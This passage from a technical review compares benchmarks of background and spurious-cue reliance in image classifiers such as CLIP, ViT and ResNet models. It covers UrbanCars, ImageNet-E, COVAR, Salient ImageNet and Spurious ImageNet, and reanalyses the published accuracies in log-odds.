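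|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |

Larger models reliably score higher on ImageNet, but model size barely predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy predicts it only weakly, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

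Because model size and data usually increase together, Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size, using 26 pairs from 11 groups. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model was 4.2 points worse on average, but it did better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and the same in one. The pairs are not independent, since one group with four sizes supplies six of them. Scores also vary widely within groups. For example, three SigLIP 2 models of increasing size scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%. The average loss is therefore poor evidence that size does harm, and the results better support the conclusion that size does not reliably help.

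**Data size and curation.** The correlation of 0.41 for training-set size comes partly from the smallest datasets. For models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection available in four sizes, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 21.2% with 13 million pairs to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with a billion, then fell slightly to 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The same models' ImageNet accuracy kept rising, from 54.0% with a billion pairs to 74.7% with 12.8 billion. More data seems to help much less once a model can recognise cars at all.

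For curation, Sarridis and colleagues emphasise a gap of 25 points between two datasets of similar size. Models trained on the filtered DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst group and those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. The rest of their results are less favourable to filtering:

- DFNDR-2B differs from DFN-2B by an extra step, called dataset reinforcement, that adds further training signals to the pairs. DFN-2B, which has only the filtering, averaged 62.8%.
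- MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated collection, averaged 49.7%, less than the unfiltered one.
- DataComp-1B is a filtered counterpart of CommonPool-1B, and models trained on the two had the same average, 62.0%.

These averages cover different models, so none isolates the effect of the data. In seven groups of models matched in everything but the dataset, Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on larger datasets or on curated ones tended to do better. Curation probably helps, but the 25-point gain comes from the most favourable comparison available and is not typical.

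**Patch size.** A ViT-B/32 divides an image into a quarter as many patches as a ViT-B/16 does. Across seven pairs of Base models that differed only in patch size, the coarser patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six pairs, and by 6.8 points on average over all seven. In the remaining pair, trained on DataComp-1B, the model with coarser patches was better on both UrbanCars and ImageNet. There was no such loss on CelebA, perhaps because a face fills most of the picture, unlike a car in a scene.

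CounterAnimal gives the same result. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lost 23.5 points from the easy to the hard photographs, while its ViT-B/16 lost 16.5. In log-odds, the drops were 0.98 and 0.73. The difference was similar for the ImageNet-trained versions, which lost 15.5 and 10.0 points. Large patches mix more of the object with its surroundings before the model processes either, which could explain why the effect appears with both kinds of training. Increasing the image resolution also gives more patches, but it gained only 3.4 points on average on UrbanCars.

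### Why UrbanCars is not a pure background test

Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars mixes the effects of the background and the extra object. Sarridis and colleagues grouped the images by which cues were misleading and measured how strongly accuracy correlated with model size within each group.

| Misleading cue | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
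| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Extra object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models do better almost as consistently when only the background is misleading as when nothing is. This benefit mostly disappears when a cow or a traffic light next to the car suggests the wrong class. A larger model may recognise the cow better, which would make the mistake more likely because the model must call the scene urban or country and cannot answer "cow".

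Text prompts such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a pickup car" are another source of error. If a model places all cars slightly closer to the prompts for country cars, it will misclassify urban cars whatever the background. Random guessing would score about 50% in every group, so a model with a worst-group accuracy of 26.8% or 31.2% is systematically wrong in at least one group.

Rubinstein and colleagues used the names of individual car models as prompts and grouped the answers into urban and country cars. With this method, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%, while the OpenAI models in the larger study averaged 48.7%. The larger study's average includes weaker models, so the difference is not due to the prompts alone. But when Sarridis and colleagues reran their tests with 80 prompt templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy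 on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

### Why studies disagree about model size

Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models were more robust, but Sarridis and colleagues found that they were not. Both studies tested models trained on LAION-2B, and both included the same four sizes of transformer with 14-pixel patches. The log-odds drops are computed from the accuracies on CounterAnimal.

| Model, smallest first | CounterAnimal drop | Log-odds drop | UrbanCars, worst group |
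|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16.0 points | 0.86 | 72.8% |
| Huge | 12.6 points | 0.79 | 48.8% |
| Giant | 13.5 points | 0.87 | 70.0% |
| bigG | 10.6 points | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The largest model is the best in every column, but the Huge model has the second-smallest drop on CounterAnimal and by far the worst result on UrbanCars. The disagreement therefore comes more from differences between the tests than from differences between the models. In CounterAnimal, a model must pick one of 1,000 names for a clear animal in a plausible place, and better recognition of animals raises accuracy in both halves. UrbanCars has only two broad categories, and its cues were chosen to make models confuse them, so better recognition can also strengthen the effect of the cues.

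Much of the remaining difference comes from whether the drop is measured in percentage points or log-odds. From Large to bigG, the CounterAnimal drop shrinks by a third in percentage points but only by an eighth in log-odds, and the Giant model shows no improvement in log-odds. Larger image-text models make fewer mistakes against unusual backgrounds mainly because they make fewer mistakes against all backgrounds. Any reduction in the influence of the background itself from model size is small in these four models.

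## Tests with diffusion-edited backgrounds

The two halves of CounterAnimal show different animals, and objects pasted onto new scenes have rough edges. Image generators can avoid both problems by painting a new scene around an object in an existing photograph. Five tests from 2023 to 2026 do this or something similar. Their results differ on whether larger or web-trained models handle the new backgrounds better, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers made and selected the images.

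### How a generator changes the background

The generators in these tests are mostly diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise mixed into images. To make a new image, it starts from noise and removes a little at each of several dozen steps, guided by a text prompt. Editing only the background usually takes four stages.

1. A person or a segmentation program marks the object's pixels. This is the mask.
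2. A person, a captioning program or a language model writes a prompt for the new scene.
3. The generator fills the area outside the mask, which is called inpainting.
4. People or programs discard bad images.

One way to protect the object during inpainting is to put it back after every step, with as much noise as the rest of the image has at that point:

image = mask × noised original + (1 − mask) × generated background

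The mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The object and the new background merge while both are still noisy, so the generator can match the new scene to the object's edges, which simple pasting cannot do.

An edit can still change the object, especially if no mask protects it. The generator may also leave traces that lower accuracy whatever the scene, which researchers can check by running a photograph through the generator without changing the scene. Filtering can also bias the results. If researchers keep only photographs that a model classifies correctly, its accuracy starts near 100% and can only fall. If they keep only its errors, its accuracy starts near zero. In both cases, its score is no longer comparable with those of models that weren't used to select the photographs.

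### ImageNet-E

For *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used existing masks to edit 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes. They chose animals partly because their generator drew people badly. They made backgrounds simpler or more complex by steering the strength of the image's frequency components. They also replaced backgrounds with those of other ImageNet photographs, the edit closest to a change of place.

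As a control, noise was added to the photographs and then removed without steering. This lowered the scores of the ordinary ImageNet classifiers by 0.7 to 2.1 points and those of zero-shot CLIP models by 3.2 to 6.0 points.

The table shows results for the random backgrounds. The last two columns are computed from the accuracies.

| Model | Original | Random background | Drop | Share of accuracy lost | Log-odds drop |
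|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 79.4% | 13.3 points | 14% | 1.19 |
| ViT-S | 94.1% | 81.1% | 13.1 points | 14% | 1.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.4% | 84.4% | 11.0 points | 12% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.1% | 88.1% | 7.9 points | 8% | 1.19 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 90.4% | 6.0 points | 6% | 1.05 |
| EfficientNet-L2, extra data | 97.6% | 90.7% | 6.9 points | 7% | 1.44 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 74.1% | 47.7% | 26.4 points | 36% | 1.14 |
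| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 59.9% | 20.1 points | 25% | 0.98 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 69.3% | 18.4 points | 21% | 1.14 |

Within each family, larger models lost less accuracy, both in percentage points and as a share of their starting accuracy, and CLIP lost much more than the supervised models. On the log-odds scale, however, CLIP's drops were no larger than those of the supervised models, and only ConvNeXt clearly improved with size. EfficientNet-L2 had one of the smallest drops in percentage points but the largest in log-odds.

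Some of CLIP's drop probably comes from the image generator rather than the scene. Measured from the control images instead of the originals, the drop in log-odds is 0.70 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 1.17 for the supervised ViT-B/16. By this measure, the new backgrounds affected CLIP less than the supervised model, although CLIP made many more errors on them.

Self-supervised pretraining helped a little. A ViT-B pretrained as a masked autoencoder and fine-tuned on ImageNet lost 8.2 points, compared with 11.0 for a ViT-B trained with labels from the start (1.22 versus 1.34 in log-odds). Fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet raised its accuracy on the original photographs to 93.7%, but the model still lost 18.2 points on the random backgrounds.

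### LANCE

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edited photographs without a mask. A captioning program described each photograph, and a language model changed one part of the caption, such as the background, the subject or an adjective. Stable Diffusion then redrew the photograph to fit the new caption, reusing its attention maps for the original to preserve the layout. The test set has 781 edited images from 15 ImageNet classes that have strong spurious cues, including "dog sled" and "howler monkey".

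On these images, ResNet-50 lost 5.8 points of accuracy, a ViT-B 6.4, a ConvNeXt 4.2 and CLIP 8.0. CLIP started at 56.3%, so it lost 14% of its original accuracy, compared with 5% to 8% for the others. But in log-odds, its drop of 0.32 was about the same as ResNet-50's 0.33 and smaller than the ViT-B's 0.44. The test includes only one size of each model, so it doesn't show whether size helps.

It is also a poor test of backgrounds alone. The accuracies pool all five kinds of edit, although background edits changed the models' confidence most. Redrawing a photograph with its original caption changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but the object may still change when the caption does. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) hid the backgrounds of the original and edited images and still found much lower accuracy on the edited ones, so the objects must have changed.

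People found the edits more convincing. In a study with 15 volunteers, the original label remained plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. Background edits scored lowest on whether the image showed the requested change, partly because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region.

Prabhu and colleagues also used CLIP, one of the models evaluated on this test, to choose the editing settings and to discard images that did not match their new captions. The edited set therefore favours changes that CLIP can detect, and the effect on CLIP's own accuracy is hard to predict.

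### ObjectCompose

Malik and colleagues wanted stronger protection for the object. A segmentation program outlines it from the class name, and a version of Stable Diffusion made for inpainting fills in the rest. At each step the generator estimates the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

noise estimate = estimate without prompt + 7.5 × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

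The prompt was the class name, an automatic caption of the original photograph, or a request for a coloured or textured background. The main comparison uses 1,000 images. The results below are for captions and textures, and include the share of its starting accuracy that each model lost.

| Model | Original | Caption background | Share lost | Textured background | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
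| ResNet-50 | 98.5% | 93.9% | 5% | 85.5% | 13% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.1% | 94.5% | 5% | 90.1% | 9% |
| ViT-T | 95.5% | 85.5% | 10% | 64.7% | 32% |
| ViT-S | 97.5% | 89.1% | 9% | 80.4% | 18% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.9% | 68.8% | 7% | 49.6% | 33% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.4% | 72.3% | 9% | 62.4% | 21% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.8% | 79.2% | 10% | 67.0% | 24% |
| EVA-CLIP B/16 | 89.2% | 82.1% | 8% | 74.4% | 17% |
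| EVA-CLIP L/14 | 91.1% | 82.5% | 9% | 80.8% | 11% |
| EVA-CLIP E/14+ | 94.6% | 86.9% | 8% | 85.6% | 10% |

The effect of size depends on the kind of background. With textures, larger models lost less within every family except CLIP, whose largest transformer lost more than the middle one. With captions, CLIP's losses grew with size, from 5.1 to 7.1 to 8.6 points, while the other families changed little.

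The test measures how well models tolerate unfamiliar surroundings, which is only part of background reliance. It doesn't include misleading backgrounds, such as a beach behind a cow. The backgrounds generated from captions largely recreate the original scene, because the captions describe the original photograph, and the coloured textures don't depict a place.

The choice of photographs puts the ImageNet models at a disadvantage. Malik and colleagues selected photographs that seven of these models mostly classified correctly, then tested the same seven. The models average 97.7% on the originals, and some of their drop in accuracy is a return to their normal level. CLIP and EVA-CLIP, an image-text model with a more stable training method, were not used to select the photographs.

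Unexpectedly, prompts that contained only the class name lowered the average accuracy of the seven ImageNet models by 3.0 points but raised that of CLIP by 4.2. Malik and colleagues suggest that CLIP gained because a CLIP text encoder guides the generator. If so, the generator produced backgrounds with features that CLIP associates with the class name, and CLIP used them. CLIP may also have gained simply because the new backgrounds were less cluttered.

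### The background images of ImageNet-D

For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated whole images instead of editing photographs. They prompted Stable Diffusion with combinations of 113 object classes and 468 backgrounds, such as a backpack in a wheat field. CLIP's ViT-L/14 classified 95.8% of these images correctly, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs, so unusual backgrounds alone did little to lower its accuracy.

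To make the test hard, the researchers kept only images that three CLIP models and an ImageNet ResNet-50 all got wrong. Paid workers then checked that the named object was recognisable. This left 3,764 images with varied backgrounds.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D backgrounds | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.4% | 82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1% | 10.5% | 85% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 7.7% | 89% |
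| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5% | 21.5% | 66% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1% | 18.7% | 71% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 20.6% | 70% |

The CLIP models lost 41 to 47 points and the others lost 55 to 62, so web pretraining helped on both measures. It helped even though most of the models used to filter the images were CLIP models, which should have made the images especially hard for other CLIP models. But CLIP may also have an advantage on images from a text-guided generator, as its score on the unfiltered images suggests. Larger size did not help here, since the ViT-L/16 did worse than the ViT-B/16, though it was also less accurate on ImageNet.

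None of these drops measures background reliance directly. The images have no original versions to compare with, and the filter keeps images that are hard for any reason, including an odd-looking object.

### COVAR

The newest of the five tests is COVAR, which Agarwal and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in June 2026. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture, and used the image-editing model Emu2 to put each object in 20 places, such as a beach, a railway track and a living room. This gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 more versions of each image, with changes such as a different size, viewpoint or rotation, for a total of 396,000.

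CLIP's ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average when only the background changed. The loss was small or zero for classes such as chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live by streams).

Some backgrounds led to particular wrong answers. CLIP often predicted "locomotive" or "bullet train" for images with a railway track, whatever the object was, which is a clear case of background reliance.

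Emu2 is prompted to leave the subject intact, but no mask enforces this, and COVAR has no control like the one in ImageNet-E. The accuracy loss alone therefore does not show how much harm the background did. To estimate that harm, Agarwal and colleagues applied their attribution method to 18 CLIP-type models and recorded the share of errors it attributed to the background.

### Background-driven errors per image

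The published figures need one more step before they can show whether larger models rely less on backgrounds. For the ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the images with changed backgrounds was 59.7%, and the table lists 16.9% background-driven errors and 49.8% confusions between similar-looking classes. These two figures add up to 66.7%, but the model was wrong on only 40.3% of the images. They must therefore be shares of the errors, and multiplying by the error rate converts them to shares of all images:

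40.3% × 16.9% = 6.8%

The same calculation for three sizes of model with the same training data gives:

| Model, smallest first | Error rate | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 40.3% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 39.8% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 38.4% | 17.8% | 6.8% |

Larger models made slightly fewer errors overall, but their rate of background-driven errors was no lower. The differences in that rate are too small to matter, since all 33,000 images come from only 1,650 photographs.

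Background-driven errors also explain at most 7.5 of the 23.8 points of accuracy that CLIP lost. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the images, and 15.6% of those errors were background-driven, which is 7.5% of all images. The limit assumes that none of the background-driven errors occurred on the original photographs. The other 16 or more points must come from something else, such as objects that Emu2 altered or background effects that the attribution method misses.

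### Patch size, resolution and training data

The next table applies the same conversion to models that differ in patch size, image resolution or training data.

| Model | Training data | Resolution | Share of errors | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 256 | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 224 | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| SigLIP 2 B/32 | WebLI | 256 | 36.0% | 16.3% |
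| SigLIP 2 B/16 | WebLI | 384 | 19.8% | 7.1% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | WebLI | 512 | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 224 | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 224 | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 224 | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 336 | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 224 | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 224 | 15.7% | 6.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 224 | 16.2% | 6.0% |
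| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 378 | 15.9% | 5.5% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce background reliance. The DataComp and SigLIP 2 models support this, although the SigLIP 2 pair also differs in resolution. The two OpenAI models do not, because the one with larger patches has a slightly lower share.

Coarse attribution maps could explain part of the effect. A square object 60 pixels wide in the centre of a 224-pixel-wide image fills 39% of the area of the nine 32-pixel patches it touches, but 88% of the area of the sixteen 16-pixel patches it touches. Even if both models used exactly the patches that contain the object, the coarser map would cover more background and be more likely to count as background-driven.

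Coarse maps did not raise the share in the OpenAI pair, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the DataComp result deserves caution because, in the comparison of 194 models, the DataComp pair was the exception in which the model with larger patches did better on UrbanCars, where misleading backgrounds directly lower accuracy.

Higher resolution helped OpenAI's ViT-L by about one percentage point and the ViT-H by half that, but had no effect on SigLIP 2. Among the ViT-L models at the same resolution, background-driven errors affected 5.9% of images for DataComp-1B, 6.4% for DFN-2B, 6.8% for LAION-2B and 7.4% for OpenAI's data. Models trained on filtered data made fewer of these errors, but the differences are small and each dataset has only one model.

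### Small objects

Shrinking the object raised the share of errors driven by the background more than any other change. Agarwal and colleagues placed the image on a canvas up to eight times larger and used Stable Diffusion to fill in the surroundings. For the ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 30.1% and the background-driven share of errors rose from 16.9% to 35.5%. A new viewpoint lowered the model's accuracy almost as much, to 32.2%, but left the share almost unchanged at 17.1%, so harder images do not always raise the share.

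Models rely more on the background when the object is small and gives them less evidence, as with the distant cow on the beach. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track at its normal size but called it a freight car when it was smaller. In ImageNet-E, Li and colleagues tested the effect of size separately by shrinking animals to 5% of the image without choosing a misleading background. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 21.3 points and ConvNeXt-B's by 9.5.

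Two features of the test probably add to the rise. The larger canvas contains more generated scenery, which may include new objects that suggest a wrong class. An object that filled a 224-pixel image would also be 28 pixels wide after an eightfold reduction in width, which is smaller than a 32-pixel patch, so no attribution map could separate it from its surroundings. The three models with 32-pixel patches all had higher shares on these images than their counterparts with 16-pixel patches. For OpenAI's models, the shares were 38.2% with 32-pixel patches and 33.9% with 16-pixel patches.

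Larger models did slightly better when the objects were small. Background-driven errors affected 24.8% of images for the ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, 23.3% for the ViT-H and 21.7% for the ViT-bigG. The larger models may extract more from the few remaining object pixels and so rely less on the background.

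## Annotated background cues compared across models

In the tests with edited photographs, researchers chose the new scenes, so they could miss cues they hadn't thought of. Researchers can instead start from a trained network, find the features that matter most to each class, and ask people which of them belong to the object. They can then corrupt only the regions that people assigned to the background and compare how much accuracy different models lose.

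### Labelling a network's features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) classifies features as core if they are always part of the object and spurious otherwise. Fingers in photographs of sticking plasters, for example, are spurious. Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because people can recognise its features more easily.

1. **Pick the features.** The network's last layer before the output gives 2,048 numbers per image. For each class, they took the training images that the network assigned to it, averaged each feature over them, and multiplied the average by the feature's weight in the class score. They kept the five features with the largest products.
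2. **Show them.** For each feature, annotators saw the five images that activated it most, heat maps of where it responded, and copies altered to strengthen it. The copies help when a heat map is ambiguous. In one case the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.
3. **Label them.** Five paid workers judged whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose either of the last two, the feature counted as spurious.
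4. **Extend the labels.** For each feature, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated it most and used its heat map on each one as a soft mask. In a second study, most workers agreed for 152 of the 160 spurious features that the strongest and weakest of these images showed the same thing.

Of the 1,160 features, five for each of 232 classes, 160 were spurious. All five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so a longer list would probably have included more of them.

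Singla and Feizi then added noise to one masked region at a time and tested an ordinary ResNet-50. Without noise, it recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, four convolutional networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones. But the core and spurious results came from different images, and the spurious masks often covered part of the object.

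### Forty-two models under the same noise

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. For example, one feature that seems to detect mountains is spurious for "marmot" and "ski" but core for "volcano" and "valley".

They also changed the test by combining the core masks for each image, enlarging the combined mask, and adding noise either inside it or everywhere outside it, using the same 226,946 images for both. Their measure, relative core sensitivity, uses the same formula as relative foreground sensitivity. The table shows ten of their 42 models. Its last column, computed from the accuracies, is the fall in log-odds when the noise is outside the mask.

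| Model | No noise | Noise on surroundings | Noise on object | Relative core sensitivity | Log-odds lost, surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 75.1% | 53.5% | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 80.8% | 60.8% | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 70.0% | 0.34 | 0.57 |
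| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/32 | 87.6% | 82.6% | 74.7% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The average relative core sensitivity was 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks, and zero-shot CLIP transformers scored lowest. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features. The last column doesn't support this, since noise on the surroundings reduced accuracy less for the supervised and CLIP transformers than for the ordinary ResNet-50. Transformers score low mainly because noise on the object reduces their accuracy very little. DeiT-B lost only 4.1 points when the noise was on the object, so the noise may have been too weak to show which region the model was using.

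CLIP was also at a disadvantage on ordinary accuracy because the ImageNet models had been trained on the test images, which come from ImageNet's training set. Even so, adding noise to the surroundings reduced accuracy, in log-odds, slightly less for CLIP's two transformers than for the original ViTs with the same patch sizes, though DeiT-B/16's accuracy fell less than either CLIP model's.

Singla and colleagues report that model size had "small and inconsistent effects". From the smallest to the largest of three models, relative core sensitivity rose from 0.20 to 0.22 for DeiT, but fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for Swin and from 0.52 to 0.27 for the original ViT. Larger patches lowered it in both the original ViT and CLIP. Larger models also resist noise better in general, and the measure tries to cancel out this effect, so it could miss a modest benefit of size.

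Training method mattered at least as much as size. Singla and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50s without data augmentation, and these averaged 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the pretrained ResNet-50 in the table. That difference is almost as large as the gap between transformers and convolutional networks, although the pretrained network had seen the test images and the new ones had not. Singla and colleagues suspect that heavy augmentation, which most recent transformers use, sometimes corrupts the object and so makes its surroundings more useful.

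Adding noise outside the core regions in some training batches, and penalising the network for being sensitive to changes there, raised accuracy with noisy surroundings from 52.0% to 63.9%. Ordinary accuracy did not fall (74.4% before and 75.0% after), whereas it did when Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds. The difference may be because this method leaves many training images unaltered.

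### Four models on the same cues

Averages over 1,000 classes can hide strong reliance on a few cues. Singla and colleagues illustrate some of the strongest cues and give results for four models. They added noise to each cue's region in the 65 images that showed it most clearly. The table gives three examples and an average over the 22 background cues with complete results, computed from the published figures.

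| Cue's class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtle | −73.8 points | −35.4 | −30.8 | −53.8 |
| Three-toed sloth | −64.6 | −24.6 | −4.6 | −67.7 |
| Police van | −44.6 | −16.9 | −13.8 | −3.1 |
| Average of 22 cues | −43.9 | −18.5 | −16.0 | −43.4 |
| Average accuracy before noise | 94.5% | 92.6% | 87.6% | 77.4% |

CLIP looks much worse here than the supervised ViT-B/32, a transformer with the same patch size. CLIP's accuracy on the sloths fell from 67.7% to zero. The log-odds drop calculated from the average accuracies is 1.9 for CLIP and 1.0 for the supervised ViT-B/32, so CLIP's lower starting point doesn't explain the difference. EfficientNet-B7 lost less than half as much as ResNet-50, the other convolutional network.

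However, these cues are a selection of striking examples, and the noise follows the heat map of the spurious feature, which may cover part of the animal. The gap between CLIP and the supervised ViT nearly disappears in the larger test, where the noise stays off the object. Some of CLIP's drop may therefore come from noise on the sloth rather than on the branches.

Spurious features can also help a model classify correctly. In one photograph, most of a matchstick was outside the frame, and the flame led the network to the right answer. Singla and colleagues looked for classes in which an adversarially trained ResNet-50's core and spurious features pointed in opposite directions. The spurious features seemed to cause wrong predictions in 84 of these classes and to prevent them in 17.

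### Human outlines instead of heat maps

People drew the object outlines in RIVAL10, so it doesn't rely on a network to locate the object. The study by Moayeri and colleagues covers only ten coarse classes, and each model needed a new linear classifier on its frozen features. All the models then scored above 90%, so ordinary accuracy can't explain much of the differences in background reliance.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, followed by ResNets trained with SimCLR. CLIP training also lowered it in both ResNets and transformers. In the larger study, self-supervised training lowered relative core sensitivity by 0.15 on average in ResNets but raised it by 0.10 in transformers. The two results are compatible because the contrastive transformers in the RIVAL10 study were all CLIP models, while the larger study's self-supervised transformers were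 trained with DINO and MoCo-v3.

Noise strength may explain much of the apparent weakness of transformers. Moayeri and colleagues varied the noise's standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.82, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Transformers' foreground sensitivity was sometimes lower than ResNets' under weak noise, but it rose as the noise got stronger, while ResNets' barely changed. Singla and colleagues used only 0.25, near the weak end of that range.

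Transformers also did better than the other models when plain grey replaced the background, while SimCLR models and adversarially trained ResNets lost the most accuracy. New linear classifiers trained on the grey-background images kept accuracy high only when they used the transformers' features. The transformers apparently encoded the object well, even if they also used the background.

DeiT had much lower foreground sensitivity than the original ViT. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that DeiT's heavy augmentation is responsible, but the original ViT was also pretrained on more data (ImageNet-21k rather than ImageNet). Sensitivity also varied by object. For ships and cats, several models of similar size were often more sensitive to noise on the background than on the object, and heat maps for the ships highlighted water and coasts.

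### Photographs with the cue but no object

Adding noise to a region shows whether a model uses it, but not whether the region alone can cause a wrong answer. Hard ImageNet and some other tests instead hide the object with a mask that follows its outline or with a box. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that an outline mask still reveals the object's shape and a box can hide much of the picture. They collected real photographs that show a cue without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

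To find the cues, they also started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but looked for patterns of features that vary together within a class (its principal components). For each pattern, they altered a plain grey image to strengthen the pattern. For example, if the resulting image showed a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently classified it as "hummingbird", the feeder was probably a strong enough cue to mislead the network by itself. One person reviewed ten patterns for each class and a second checked the positive cases, leaving 322 cues in 233 classes.

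Neuhaus and colleagues then built Spurious ImageNet by searching OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, for images that strongly activated 100 of the cues. They kept 75 images per cue. Two people had to agree that each image showed the cue but not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to give it the wrong class. Some classifiers labelled graffiti as a freight car, eucalyptus leaves as a koala, and bees on a feeder as a hummingbird.

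The score is an AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher class score to a random real photograph of, say, a hummingbird than to a random cue-only one. A model that always scores the real photograph higher gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The table shows averages over the 100 cues.

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | AUC | AUC after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | none | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
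| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 (transformer) | none | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| ConvNeXt-L | LAION-2B captions | 87.8% | 0.879 | 0.884 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B captions | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |
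| EVA-G/14 | masked images | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k cut the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half for ConvNeXt-L and by almost half for ViT-B. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so pretraining on it can teach a model to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. Most of the gain remained after fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which have no labels for those objects, so it can't come only from having a better label available. Before fine-tuning, the models scored slightly higher, at 0.943 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.931 for ViT-B.

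ConvNeXt-L pretrained on LAION-2B's two billion captioned images scored 0.879, below the version pretrained on the smaller, labelled ImageNet-21k, despite higher ImageNet accuracy. Size made little visible difference among the pretrained models. EVA-G, a giant transformer, scored 0.919 and the much smaller ViT-B scored 0.917, though their pretraining differed.

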